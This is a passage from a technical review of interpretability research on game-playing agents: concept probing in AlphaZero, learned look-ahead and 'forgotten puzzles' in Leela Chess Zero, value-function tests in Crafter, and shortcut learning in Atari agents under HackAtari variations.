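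In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked when human chess concepts become readable from the network during training. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as material (the pieces each side has), king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as the presence of a fork. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a linear probe for every concept at every layer and at many stages of training. As controls, they trained probes on the network's input and probes to predict random numbers.

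Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input. Since the input already contains the full position, the network had made existing information more accessible. Many concepts became readable at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run developed very similarly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

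McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. AlphaZero was trained to estimate who is winning, and many of the concepts they probed for are terms in a formula for judging that. A network could represent all of these concepts without representing anything about what happens after a particular move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for vectors that could explain its choice of a plan. They kept a vector only if another network could learn the concept from examples and the vector was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

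They also tested whether such vectors can affect play, using familiar strategic themes. Strengthening a theme's vector in the activations could make the network solve more puzzles on that theme, and the vectors that identified their theme most accurately helped the most.

Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first solved puzzles illustrating three or four of the new concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

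| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The pawn's new position weakens the area around Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move instead and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it.

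The tests were small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the second set may have been easier. If the improvement is real, AlphaZero's choices follow patterns that experts can learn from a few examples. But the lines they studied came from the search, so we can't tell from this study whether the network looks ahead by itself.

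### Activation patching on one puzzle

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without Leela's search. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. A bot that plays this way, with a slightly smaller network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

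The network learned to match the results of searches guided by an earlier version of itself. Its training signal therefore encouraged it to reproduce the conclusions of looking ahead, unlike the Sokoban agent's. It could do this by looking ahead itself or by recognising the kinds of position in which a search tends to favour a certain move.

Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called *attention heads* pass information between squares, computing for each pair how much to pass from one to the other. The network scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

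In one of the puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. A player who looked ahead would choose the knight move because it makes this checkmate possible.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network's choice depends on something similar. The researchers make a second board with a small change on h6, so that the knight move is no longer good. They run the network on both boards and save the activations. Then they run it on the original board again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the replaced activations contained information the network needed to choose it. They repeat this for every square in every layer.

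In the early layers, replacing h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the boards differ there. In the late layers, replacing g6 has the largest effect, and this is the square from which the network reads the knight move's score. In the middle layers, replacing h4 has the largest effect. The boards are the same at h4 and the knight doesn't go there, so by this stage the network must have stored information at h4 that is relevant to whether the knight move is good.

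### The square of a future move

To find out how general this is, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. From the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500. They also selected board changes that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the smaller network.

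They measured the effects in *log odds*, the logarithm of a move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55.

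One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. The researchers set this connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

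Another experiment tested more directly whether a move's consequences affect the network's choice. Some heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. A "rook head", for example, links each square to those a rook could reach from it. In puzzles that continue after the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece making that move and blocked what they pass on from its landing square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself but not what the piece would do next. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The choice of the first move therefore depends on what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

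Finally, a simple probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The probe was given the first move's landing square. Leela solves all the puzzles used, and the replies in them are largely forced. Without those conditions, there might be no single third move to predict.

These results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the predictions decoders made from OpenAI Five's memory, because altering the information about the future changed the present choice. But they don't fully exclude a learned pattern, such as that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain file. The h4 square would matter to that pattern too. The experiment with the piece heads makes it less likely that the network relies on a pattern tied to one kind of position, since the same kind of block worked across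 many puzzles. Still, a large set of patterns built from piece movements would be hard to distinguish from looking ahead, and at some point the distinction may be mostly verbal.

### Further ahead and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, patching had little effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence is solid only for the third move and, in some types of position, the fifth, although Cruz describes Leela as processing information up to seven moves ahead.

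How far the network looks ahead depends greatly on the position. The effect of a future move was strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved, and the player's next move landed on another square. It was weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This order held for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found was much more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other puzzles.

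Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. This required puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally but strongly favored one continuation after each. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the *other* line, as we would expect if the network compared where the two lines lead. The effects were modest, though, and the groups of puzzles were small, some with only 36 or 49.

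According to Cruz, the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. One proposed next step is to try chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would no longer match the consequences.

Cruz also noticed that the head in layer 12 passed information back along the best line even in puzzles where Leela chose another move, so Leela seemed to be tracking the winning line without playing it.

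### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined such cases by asking what Leela would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They used the *logit lens*, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives a complete policy for every layer.

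The layers' policies make sense as chess. In one example, the early layers favour captures, a later one favours checks, and only the last layers settle on the winning knight sacrifice. Playing strength also rises through the layers. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the next-to-last layer's policy scores 1670 and the full network scores 2268. With that gap, the stronger side would be expected to score about 97% of the points.

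In some puzzles, however, a middle layer favors the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could finish the winning line if someone else played the first move.

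In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, about half of those on the player's second move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions to check whether the look-ahead had failed. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe for the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than before, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

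A middle layer could find the right move without any look-ahead, because middle layers tend to rank checks and captures highly and these puzzles are mostly won by checks and captures. With 15 layers to choose from, some correct moves are certain to appear by luck. To test this explanation, the researchers took forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first, then cut the connection in layer 12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them, so in those puzzles the solution depended on information from the future move's square. In the rest, it may have depended on other connections or on the tendency to rank forcing moves highly.

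### Evidence that a preference for safety overrules the solution

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network loses the solution only in its last component, a block that processes each square separately. To find out what changes there, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas to calculate how much the moves each layer favours would change features such as the safety of the player's own king or the opponent's threats. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats.

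They then tested whether this preference causes the change. Using positions from ordinary games, they found a direction in the activations that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and shifted the next-to-last layer's activations in that direction. This raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random directions helped far less. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

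This is good evidence that a preference for safe play biases the network against the solutions, but weaker evidence that the edit uncovers solutions the network had already computed. Puzzles usually reward attack, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them even if the edit uncovered nothing. On the general set, the edited network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that nearly half of the puzzles gained were ones that no layer had solved. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before. Still, the edit worked almost twice as often when an earlier layer had found the answer.

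The network probably did not learn the safe move by training on these positions. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the most visited move was the correct one in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, so the network applied a preference that suits most games to positions where it leads to the wrong move. Leela's normal search still finds the forgotten solutions, but takes longer than it would with the next-to-last layer's policy. On solved puzzles, the last layer makes the search faster.

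### The choice of puzzles

Each study selected puzzles in which its effect was likely to appear. Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5% of the puzzles they started from, and puzzles are already unusual because most positions in a real game have no single winning move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17%, where the connection in layer 12 had less effect than all the head's other connections combined.

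The selection was reasonable because Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network ever looks ahead, and they explicitly don't claim that it always does. But we can't infer from the results how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on looking ahead. In quiet positions, several moves are about equally good, so there is no single future move to patch or probe. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one network.

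### What a right or wrong move can show

Neither strong moves nor blunders reliably show what a game agent knows, though both sides of the dispute often cite them as evidence. Many of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues discarded were easy enough for a network with only 390,000 weights, so solving a puzzle doesn't show that a network looked ahead. And in a forgotten puzzle, Leela can compute where a sacrifice leads but still play the safe move because of a learned bias.

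The network does act on this information, though too weakly, so the objection that unused information isn't knowledge doesn't apply. In one forgotten puzzle with a mate in two, the correct move had a probability of 5.8%, which fell to 1.0% when the researchers cut the connection in layer 12. This drop is enough to satisfy Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's causal condition. It is harder to say whether the *agent* knows something that one part of its network has computed and another part overrules.

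When an agent fails a test that changes the game, it may lack knowledge, its perception may be disrupted, or a habit may have overruled its look-ahead. The same explanations are possible when a superhuman Go program misjudges a simple position. Researchers can't tell which explanation applies by watching the moves alone.

Leela's network also has a value function, which Sandmann and colleagues used to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the move the same network preferred. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value function gave the correct move the better chance of winning.

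## Crafter: asking a value function "what if"

A value function may hold information about a game that the agent's moves don't reveal, as Leela's did in most of the forgotten chess puzzles. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for such information in an agent that plays the survival game Crafter. They changed one thing in the agent's observation, such as whether it carries a pickaxe, and checked whether the estimated value changed as an expert on the rules would expect. It usually did, and they conclude that the value function forms a world model. The results support the narrower claim that the value function has learned which combinations of things lead to reward.

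### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Every game has a new random world of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the nearest 9 by 7. The player has to eat, drink, sleep, fight off monsters and gather materials for tools. There are 22 achievements, and many depend on earlier ones. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, and collecting stone requires a wooden one.

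The player scores 1 point the first time it reaches each achievement in a game, loses 0.1 points for each health point lost, and gains 0.1 for each one regained. It has at most nine health points and loses them in fights or when food, water or energy has run out.

Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rewrote to run about 250 times faster, with some subtle changes (*Craftax*, 2024). They trained a standard model-free agent that has no memory and receives a list of what is in view and in its inventory instead of an image. After 10 billion steps, it reached most achievements in nearly every game, but collected a diamond in only 35% of games and ate a ripe plant in about 20%. They then froze the network and recorded 10,000 new games for their tests. All the results come from this one training run, so they don't show whether other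 agents would learn the same things.

In this kind of agent, the value function helps train the policy, but only the policy chooses actions during play. What the value function has learned may therefore not guide the agent's moves.

### Ranking altered states

For the diamond test, the researchers took the moment just before the agent first collected a diamond in a game. They made three altered copies: one without the iron pickaxe, one with stone in place of every visible diamond, and one with both changes. An expert would value the original most, because the agent can collect a diamond only there. The researchers left out moments when the agent carried enough material to make another iron pickaxe. The success rate is the share of the remaining 3,483 moments in which the value function ranked the original first.

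The other tests follow the same pattern. The table sets each success rate beside the rate that random values would achieve.

| Expected result | Success rate | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant has a higher value than unripe plant | 99.31% | 50% |
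| Visible water adds most value when health and water level are both low | 82.25% | 23% |
| A visible cow adds most value when health and food level are both low | 83.24% | 23% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late scene | 89.1% | 25% |

The researchers set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9, and measured how much visible water added to the value in each of the four cases. The addition when both levels were low had to be positive and the largest of the four. If the four numbers were random and equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen 1/4 × 15/16 of the time, or about 23%. The inventory test requires two comparisons to come out right, which would happen by chance 25% of the time if they are independent.

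The value function clearly does much better than chance, but chance is a low standard. In the diamond and iron tests, the version expected to get the higher value is always the unaltered one, and it comes one step before a reward of 1. Training had raised the value estimates for such moments. A value function that gave lower values to any unfamiliar scene would also pass. The researchers could remove this advantage by starting from scenes with neither item and adding both.

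The diamond test also doesn't establish that the pickaxe makes the diamond more valuable. Suppose the value is 1.1 with both, 1.0 with only the diamond, 0.1 with only the pickaxe and 0 with neither. The ranking is correct, yet the diamond adds 1.0 whether or not the agent can collect it. This probably didn't happen, because the inventory test shows that extra items usually lower the value. A direct check would compare how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe.

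The water and food tests do make this kind of comparison, and they are the study's best evidence that the value function combines what is in view with the agent's condition. At low health, visible water added more value at water level 0 than at 9 in 98.47% of states. For cows and food, the figure was 99.82%. Most failures came from the other part of the test, which compared health levels. When the agent had no water left, visible water added more value at health 2 than at health 9 in only 85.63% of states.

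The expert's ranking is doubtful here. In Hafner's (2021) source code for the original game, a player who has run out of water loses a health point every 16 steps, and a player with every need met regains one every 26 steps. A player at full health who never drinks again loses nine points over 144 steps, which reduces reward by 0.44 after discounting at 0.99 per step. A player at health 2 loses two points (0.16) and the chance to regain seven (0.28), which also totals 0.44. Water is therefore worth more to the weaker player mainly because of the achievements it would miss by dying sooner. When few achievements are left, the value function's ranking may be right and the expert's wrong.

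### Inventory as a measure of progress

The estimated value is high at the start of a game and falls quickly as the agent collects achievements. In one example, it was close to zero by step 300 and rose again only when the agent found a diamond at step 610. The agent can't remember what it has achieved, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the value function estimated progress from the inventory. To test this, they swapped the inventories between a moment one-fifth of the way through each game and a moment four-fifths of the way through. In 89.1% of games, the later inventory gave the lower value in both scenes. A general response to unfamiliar scenes can't explain this, because one swap lowered the value and the other raised it.

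Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward. But an agent uses up reward by reaching achievements, not by carrying items, though the two usually went together in training. If researchers gave an agent an iron sword and a full set of tools at the start of a game, all 22 achievements would still be available, but the value function would probably predict little reward. Judging the remaining reward by the inventory is a shortcut, like those researchers have found in Atari agents, though a sensible one for an agent without memory.

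The low values late in the game are also weaker evidence than they seem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a diamond 310 steps away adds only 0.04 to the value, so even a value function that correctly predicted the diamond at step 610 would have been near zero at step 300.

Naderi and colleagues report that when stone is in view, the value is typically higher without the wooden pickaxe than with it. This reverses the expected ranking, since the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They attribute the result to the strong effect of the inventory and to how common stone is. But the higher value may be correct, because an agent without a wooden pickaxe usually hasn't yet earned the point for making one and can often make one soon. An expert who ranks states for this kind of test has to estimate all the reward still to come, which takes more than knowing that collecting stone requires a pickaxe.

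### Why the agent walked into lava

Of the 10,000 recorded games, 69.0% ended when the agent entered lava. In the study's version, entering lava ended the game without reducing the reward. In the original game, lava sets the player's health to zero, which lowers the reward by 0.9 points if the player was at full health. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying because the reward already falls when the player loses health.

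If lava is free, entering it is worth 0, and continuing to play can be worth less than that. At the original game's rate of recovery, losing a health point now and regaining it 26 steps later is worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{26} \approx -0.023$$

Running out of water at full health and never drinking again has a value of −0.44. Distant rewards do little to offset such losses, since a diamond the agent is certain to collect in 300 steps is worth only 0.05, about the value lost by losing and regaining two health points. This helps explain why 64.2% of the games without a diamond ended in lava, even though the agent had at least one achievement left to earn. Of the games with a diamond, 78.0% ended in lava.

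The agent could learn this behaviour without representing death. If the predicted value is −0.1 and entering lava yields 0, the result is 0.1 better than predicted, so training makes the agent more likely to enter lava again in similar states.

Just before the agent entered lava, the predicted value was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative predicted value "depressed", and suggest that the agent recognised that it would soon lose health and chose to end the game. The figures fit the reward arithmetic, but they would be stronger evidence if compared with the same figures for moments when the agent was near lava but avoided it. In the remaining 28% of cases, the predicted value gave the agent no reason to prefer lava. Some of these may have been accidents, since the agent chooses its actions partly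 at random.

The researchers then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying from any cause. This agent loses 2 points at once if it enters lava, but 0.91 if it dies of thirst from full health (0.44 for lost health and 0.47 for the delayed penalty). Staying alive longer is therefore better even when death is certain. The second agent stopped ending its games in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

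The penalty may not account for the whole improvement. Both agents had trained for 10 billion steps, but the second agent's training was designed to end there, so its updates had shrunk to almost nothing. The first agent was a tenth of the way through a 100-billion-step schedule, and its updates were still large. After the full 100 billion steps, still without the penalty, its success rate rose to 41.7% for diamonds and 52.8% for plants.

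### Do accurate values require a world model?

Naderi and colleagues argue that a value function can't predict reward well without learning how the environment works. They also found that the success rate for a ranking rose as the agent learned to collect the relevant item. But any value function that learns from reward would improve at that point, whether or not it represented the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous. Naderi and colleagues use it for something that predicts the future from past inputs, but their tests compare estimates of total reward and don't check any prediction of what will happen next.

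Some theoretical work supports the general idea. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the actions the agent takes when given different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden and random, like Crafter. But the proofs concern agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Crafter has 22 achievements, but the game adds them into one fixed reward, so nobody can ask the agent to fetch only coal.

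With a single reward, very different worlds can produce the same values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. With best play, a square d steps from the goal has the value γ^d. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so you can't tell from the values which of the two a move leads to. Similarly, the combination of a diamond and an iron pickaxe could have the same value whether mining left behind bare ground or a wall, as long as the later rewards were the same.

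Letcher and colleagues also show when values do determine the effects of actions. They use *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward for each action in a state, whereas the Crafter value function gives only one number for the whole state. For a goal g, the Q-value of action a in state s satisfies

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

Here r_g(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′, and V_g(s′) is that state's value under the goal. If a researcher knows the rewards and the agent's values, only the probabilities P are unknown, and each goal gives one equation for them. In a world with 100 states where actions have random results, 100 suitable goals are in general enough to find the probabilities. If every action has one certain result, one goal is usually enough, because most reward functions give every possible next state a different number in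 the brackets. The maze is an exception because many of its squares share a value.

In experiments, fewer goals were often enough. In a small world of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the effects of actions almost perfectly from one goal when the outcome of each move was certain, from four when wind sometimes disturbed the moves, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. From its Q-values, they extracted a model accurate enough to train a new policy that reached target speeds, though the original agent had trained only on positions.

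An incomplete model can lead to bad plans. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on the same line of research, describes a world of 68 states in which the agent had to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square. The model extracted from 40 goals was perfect. Planning with a model from 35 goals gave a needlessly long route, and using one from 30 goals led to dangerous behaviour.

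Letcher and colleagues state that their results don't cover partly hidden environments or agents without Q-values. Both limits apply to the Crafter agent. Its value function might still represent what actions do, but good value estimates alone don't show that it does.

### Testing what an action will do

The moments that Naderi and colleagues left out could provide a better test. In 3,281 games, the agent was about to collect iron while carrying enough material to make another stone pickaxe. Researchers could remove its pickaxe and place a table beside it, leaving it one action away from a new one. If the value function represents what that action does, visible iron should add more value in this situation than when the table or one of the materials is missing. These combinations of visible iron, a missing pickaxe, a table and materials would have to be rare in training, because otherwise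 the value function could have learned their values directly from reward.

Success would show that the value function takes account of something the agent could make but doesn't have. To test for a model of actions in general, researchers would also need to check whether the network represents effects that don't change the reward. They could train probes on its activations to predict which squares and items each action would change, and compare these with probes trained only on the observation and the action. They could then edit an action's predicted effect to make the action useless, and check whether the policy stopped choosing it.

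## Atari: clustered situations and failure on easier versions

The Crafter agent could judge its progress by its inventory because the two were correlated in training. Atari games contain many more such shortcuts. Researchers also used Atari games to make some of the first maps in which a trained agent's situations formed sensible clusters, so we can compare what such maps suggest with what agents do when the game changes.

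### Early maps of an agent's situations

Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, are the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. DQN (deep Q-network), a model-free agent from DeepMind, learned to play dozens of them from the screen image. It estimates a Q-value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, includes a t-SNE map of DQN's last hidden layer. Some states that looked different but had similar values lay close together on this map.

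In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) examined such maps for three games, with 120,000 states from each. They coloured the points by facts about the game and followed the agent's path from cluster to cluster. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the wall. One group of clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging. Once the agent entered this group, it stayed there until it had finished the tunnel. A bug in the game sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the states where this happened formed their own cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel.

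Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. But their maps show activations from the layer just before the output, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of those activations. States with similar activations must therefore have similar Q-values, so, as with OpenAI Five's action embeddings, the clusters add little to what the output already shows.

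The map of Seaquest shows that a cluster's label can be misleading. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers, and earns a large bonus for surfacing with six divers. The map separated states in which the agent was carrying a diver from those in which it wasn't. Yet the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies, never collected more than two, and did not value a state more highly because it had a diver or could reach one. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. A simpler explanation for the separation is that carrying a diver determines whether the agent can surface safely, because a submarine that surfaces for air without one loses a life.

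DQN's designers limited every reward to between −1 and 1 during training so that the same settings would work for all the games. As a result, the agent received no more reward for the six-diver bonus than for destroying one enemy, although the bonus is worth far more points in the game.

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) acknowledged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* that the earlier claim to have found skills, such as digging a tunnel, had no quantitative support. They replaced the manual inspection with an algorithm that clustered the states, then counted how often the agent moved from one cluster to another. This produced a small diagram of the agent's play, and the values calculated from it closely matched DQN's estimates. The match is partly built in, because one of the three numbers the algorithm received for each state was DQN's value estimate.

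The clusters carry information about how well a game is going. The researchers built a diagram from 100 games of each title, then used it to monitor 60 new games. They stopped a game once the agent's moves between clusters looked more like those in its worst games than those in its best. The average score of the games they didn't stop was higher than that of the full set by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man. However, the researchers counted the moves between clusters from recordings, and the experiment doesn't show that the network could predict them. The recordings also came from the ordinary versions of the games, so they couldn't show whether the agent was choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

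### Making the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such wrong reasons by changing the games. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty. This group mostly made them easier, or changed only their appearance. Since the games' source code isn't public, they overwrote values in the console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations.

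The study tested six deep reinforcement learning agents on variations of 17 games. Four of them (DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN) choose actions by estimated value, and two (PPO and IMPALA) learn a policy directly. All had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, about 39 days of continuous play, and none received further training on the variations. The full list has 32 variations, though the text gives the number as 30 in one place.

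For comparison, volunteers played 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The number of people is 128 in some passages of the paper and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and the analysis kept 128 of them, eight or nine per game.

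The table shows average scores before and after the change for eight of the games.

| Game | Change | Volunteers | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
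| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The volunteers improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost more overall. IMPALA's average on the altered games was still higher than professional game testers' average on the originals.

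These percentages depend on an adjustment for luck. If M is a player's score and R is the score from pressing buttons at random, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

The adjustment makes sense because some variations make points easier to get by accident, but it can have odd effects. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were left standing. The score from random play rose from 63 to 90, so by this formula IMPALA's performance fell by 57%. The published scores suggest Bowling is one of the ten games in the count. In the other nine, IMPALA's raw score fell by about three quarters or more.

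Freeway shows how fragile the agents' skills can be. A player guides a chicken across a busy road, so stopping the cars should make the game trivial. With the cars stopped, volunteers doubled their score, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN never got across. M-DQN scored 0.4 in this version but 40 in a second one, where the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, compared with 34 in the original game. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. An agent that had learned that stationary cars are harmless should have done well in both versions.

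### Reading the ball from the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The computer's paddle follows a fixed rule, moving down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. Its height is usually close to the ball's, so an agent can learn how high the ball is from either the ball or the paddle.

To see why training might not favour the ball, suppose that an agent aims its own paddle at a mixture of the two heights. Let b be the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent's paddle, and w the weight on the ball, between 0 and 1:

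$$\text{aim} = w\,b + (1-w)\,e$$

While the opponent follows the ball, e is close to b and the aim is about right for any w. An agent that watches the ball then earns about the same reward as one that mostly watches the opponent's paddle. The paddle may be the easier cue to learn, because it is larger than the ball and moves along a single line. If the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, the aim is wrong by (1 − w)(e − b). With w = 0.2 and a gap of 50 pixels, the agent's paddle ends up 40 pixels from where it should be and misses the ball.

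Blüml and colleagues broke the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle by holding the paddle still whenever the ball was heading for the agent, which they detected by reading the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory. This change doesn't affect the ball's flight towards the agent and should, if anything, make the opponent weaker. But DQN went from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15, and C51, PPO, i-DQN and M-DQN collapsed similarly.

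IMPALA's winning margin fell only from 9 points to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Training on ordinary Pong therefore doesn't force an agent to depend on the opponent's paddle. IMPALA had also scored lower on the original game than four of the five agents that collapsed, so a high score there was no sign of robustness. Go programs that beat professionals can likewise misjudge a simple position.

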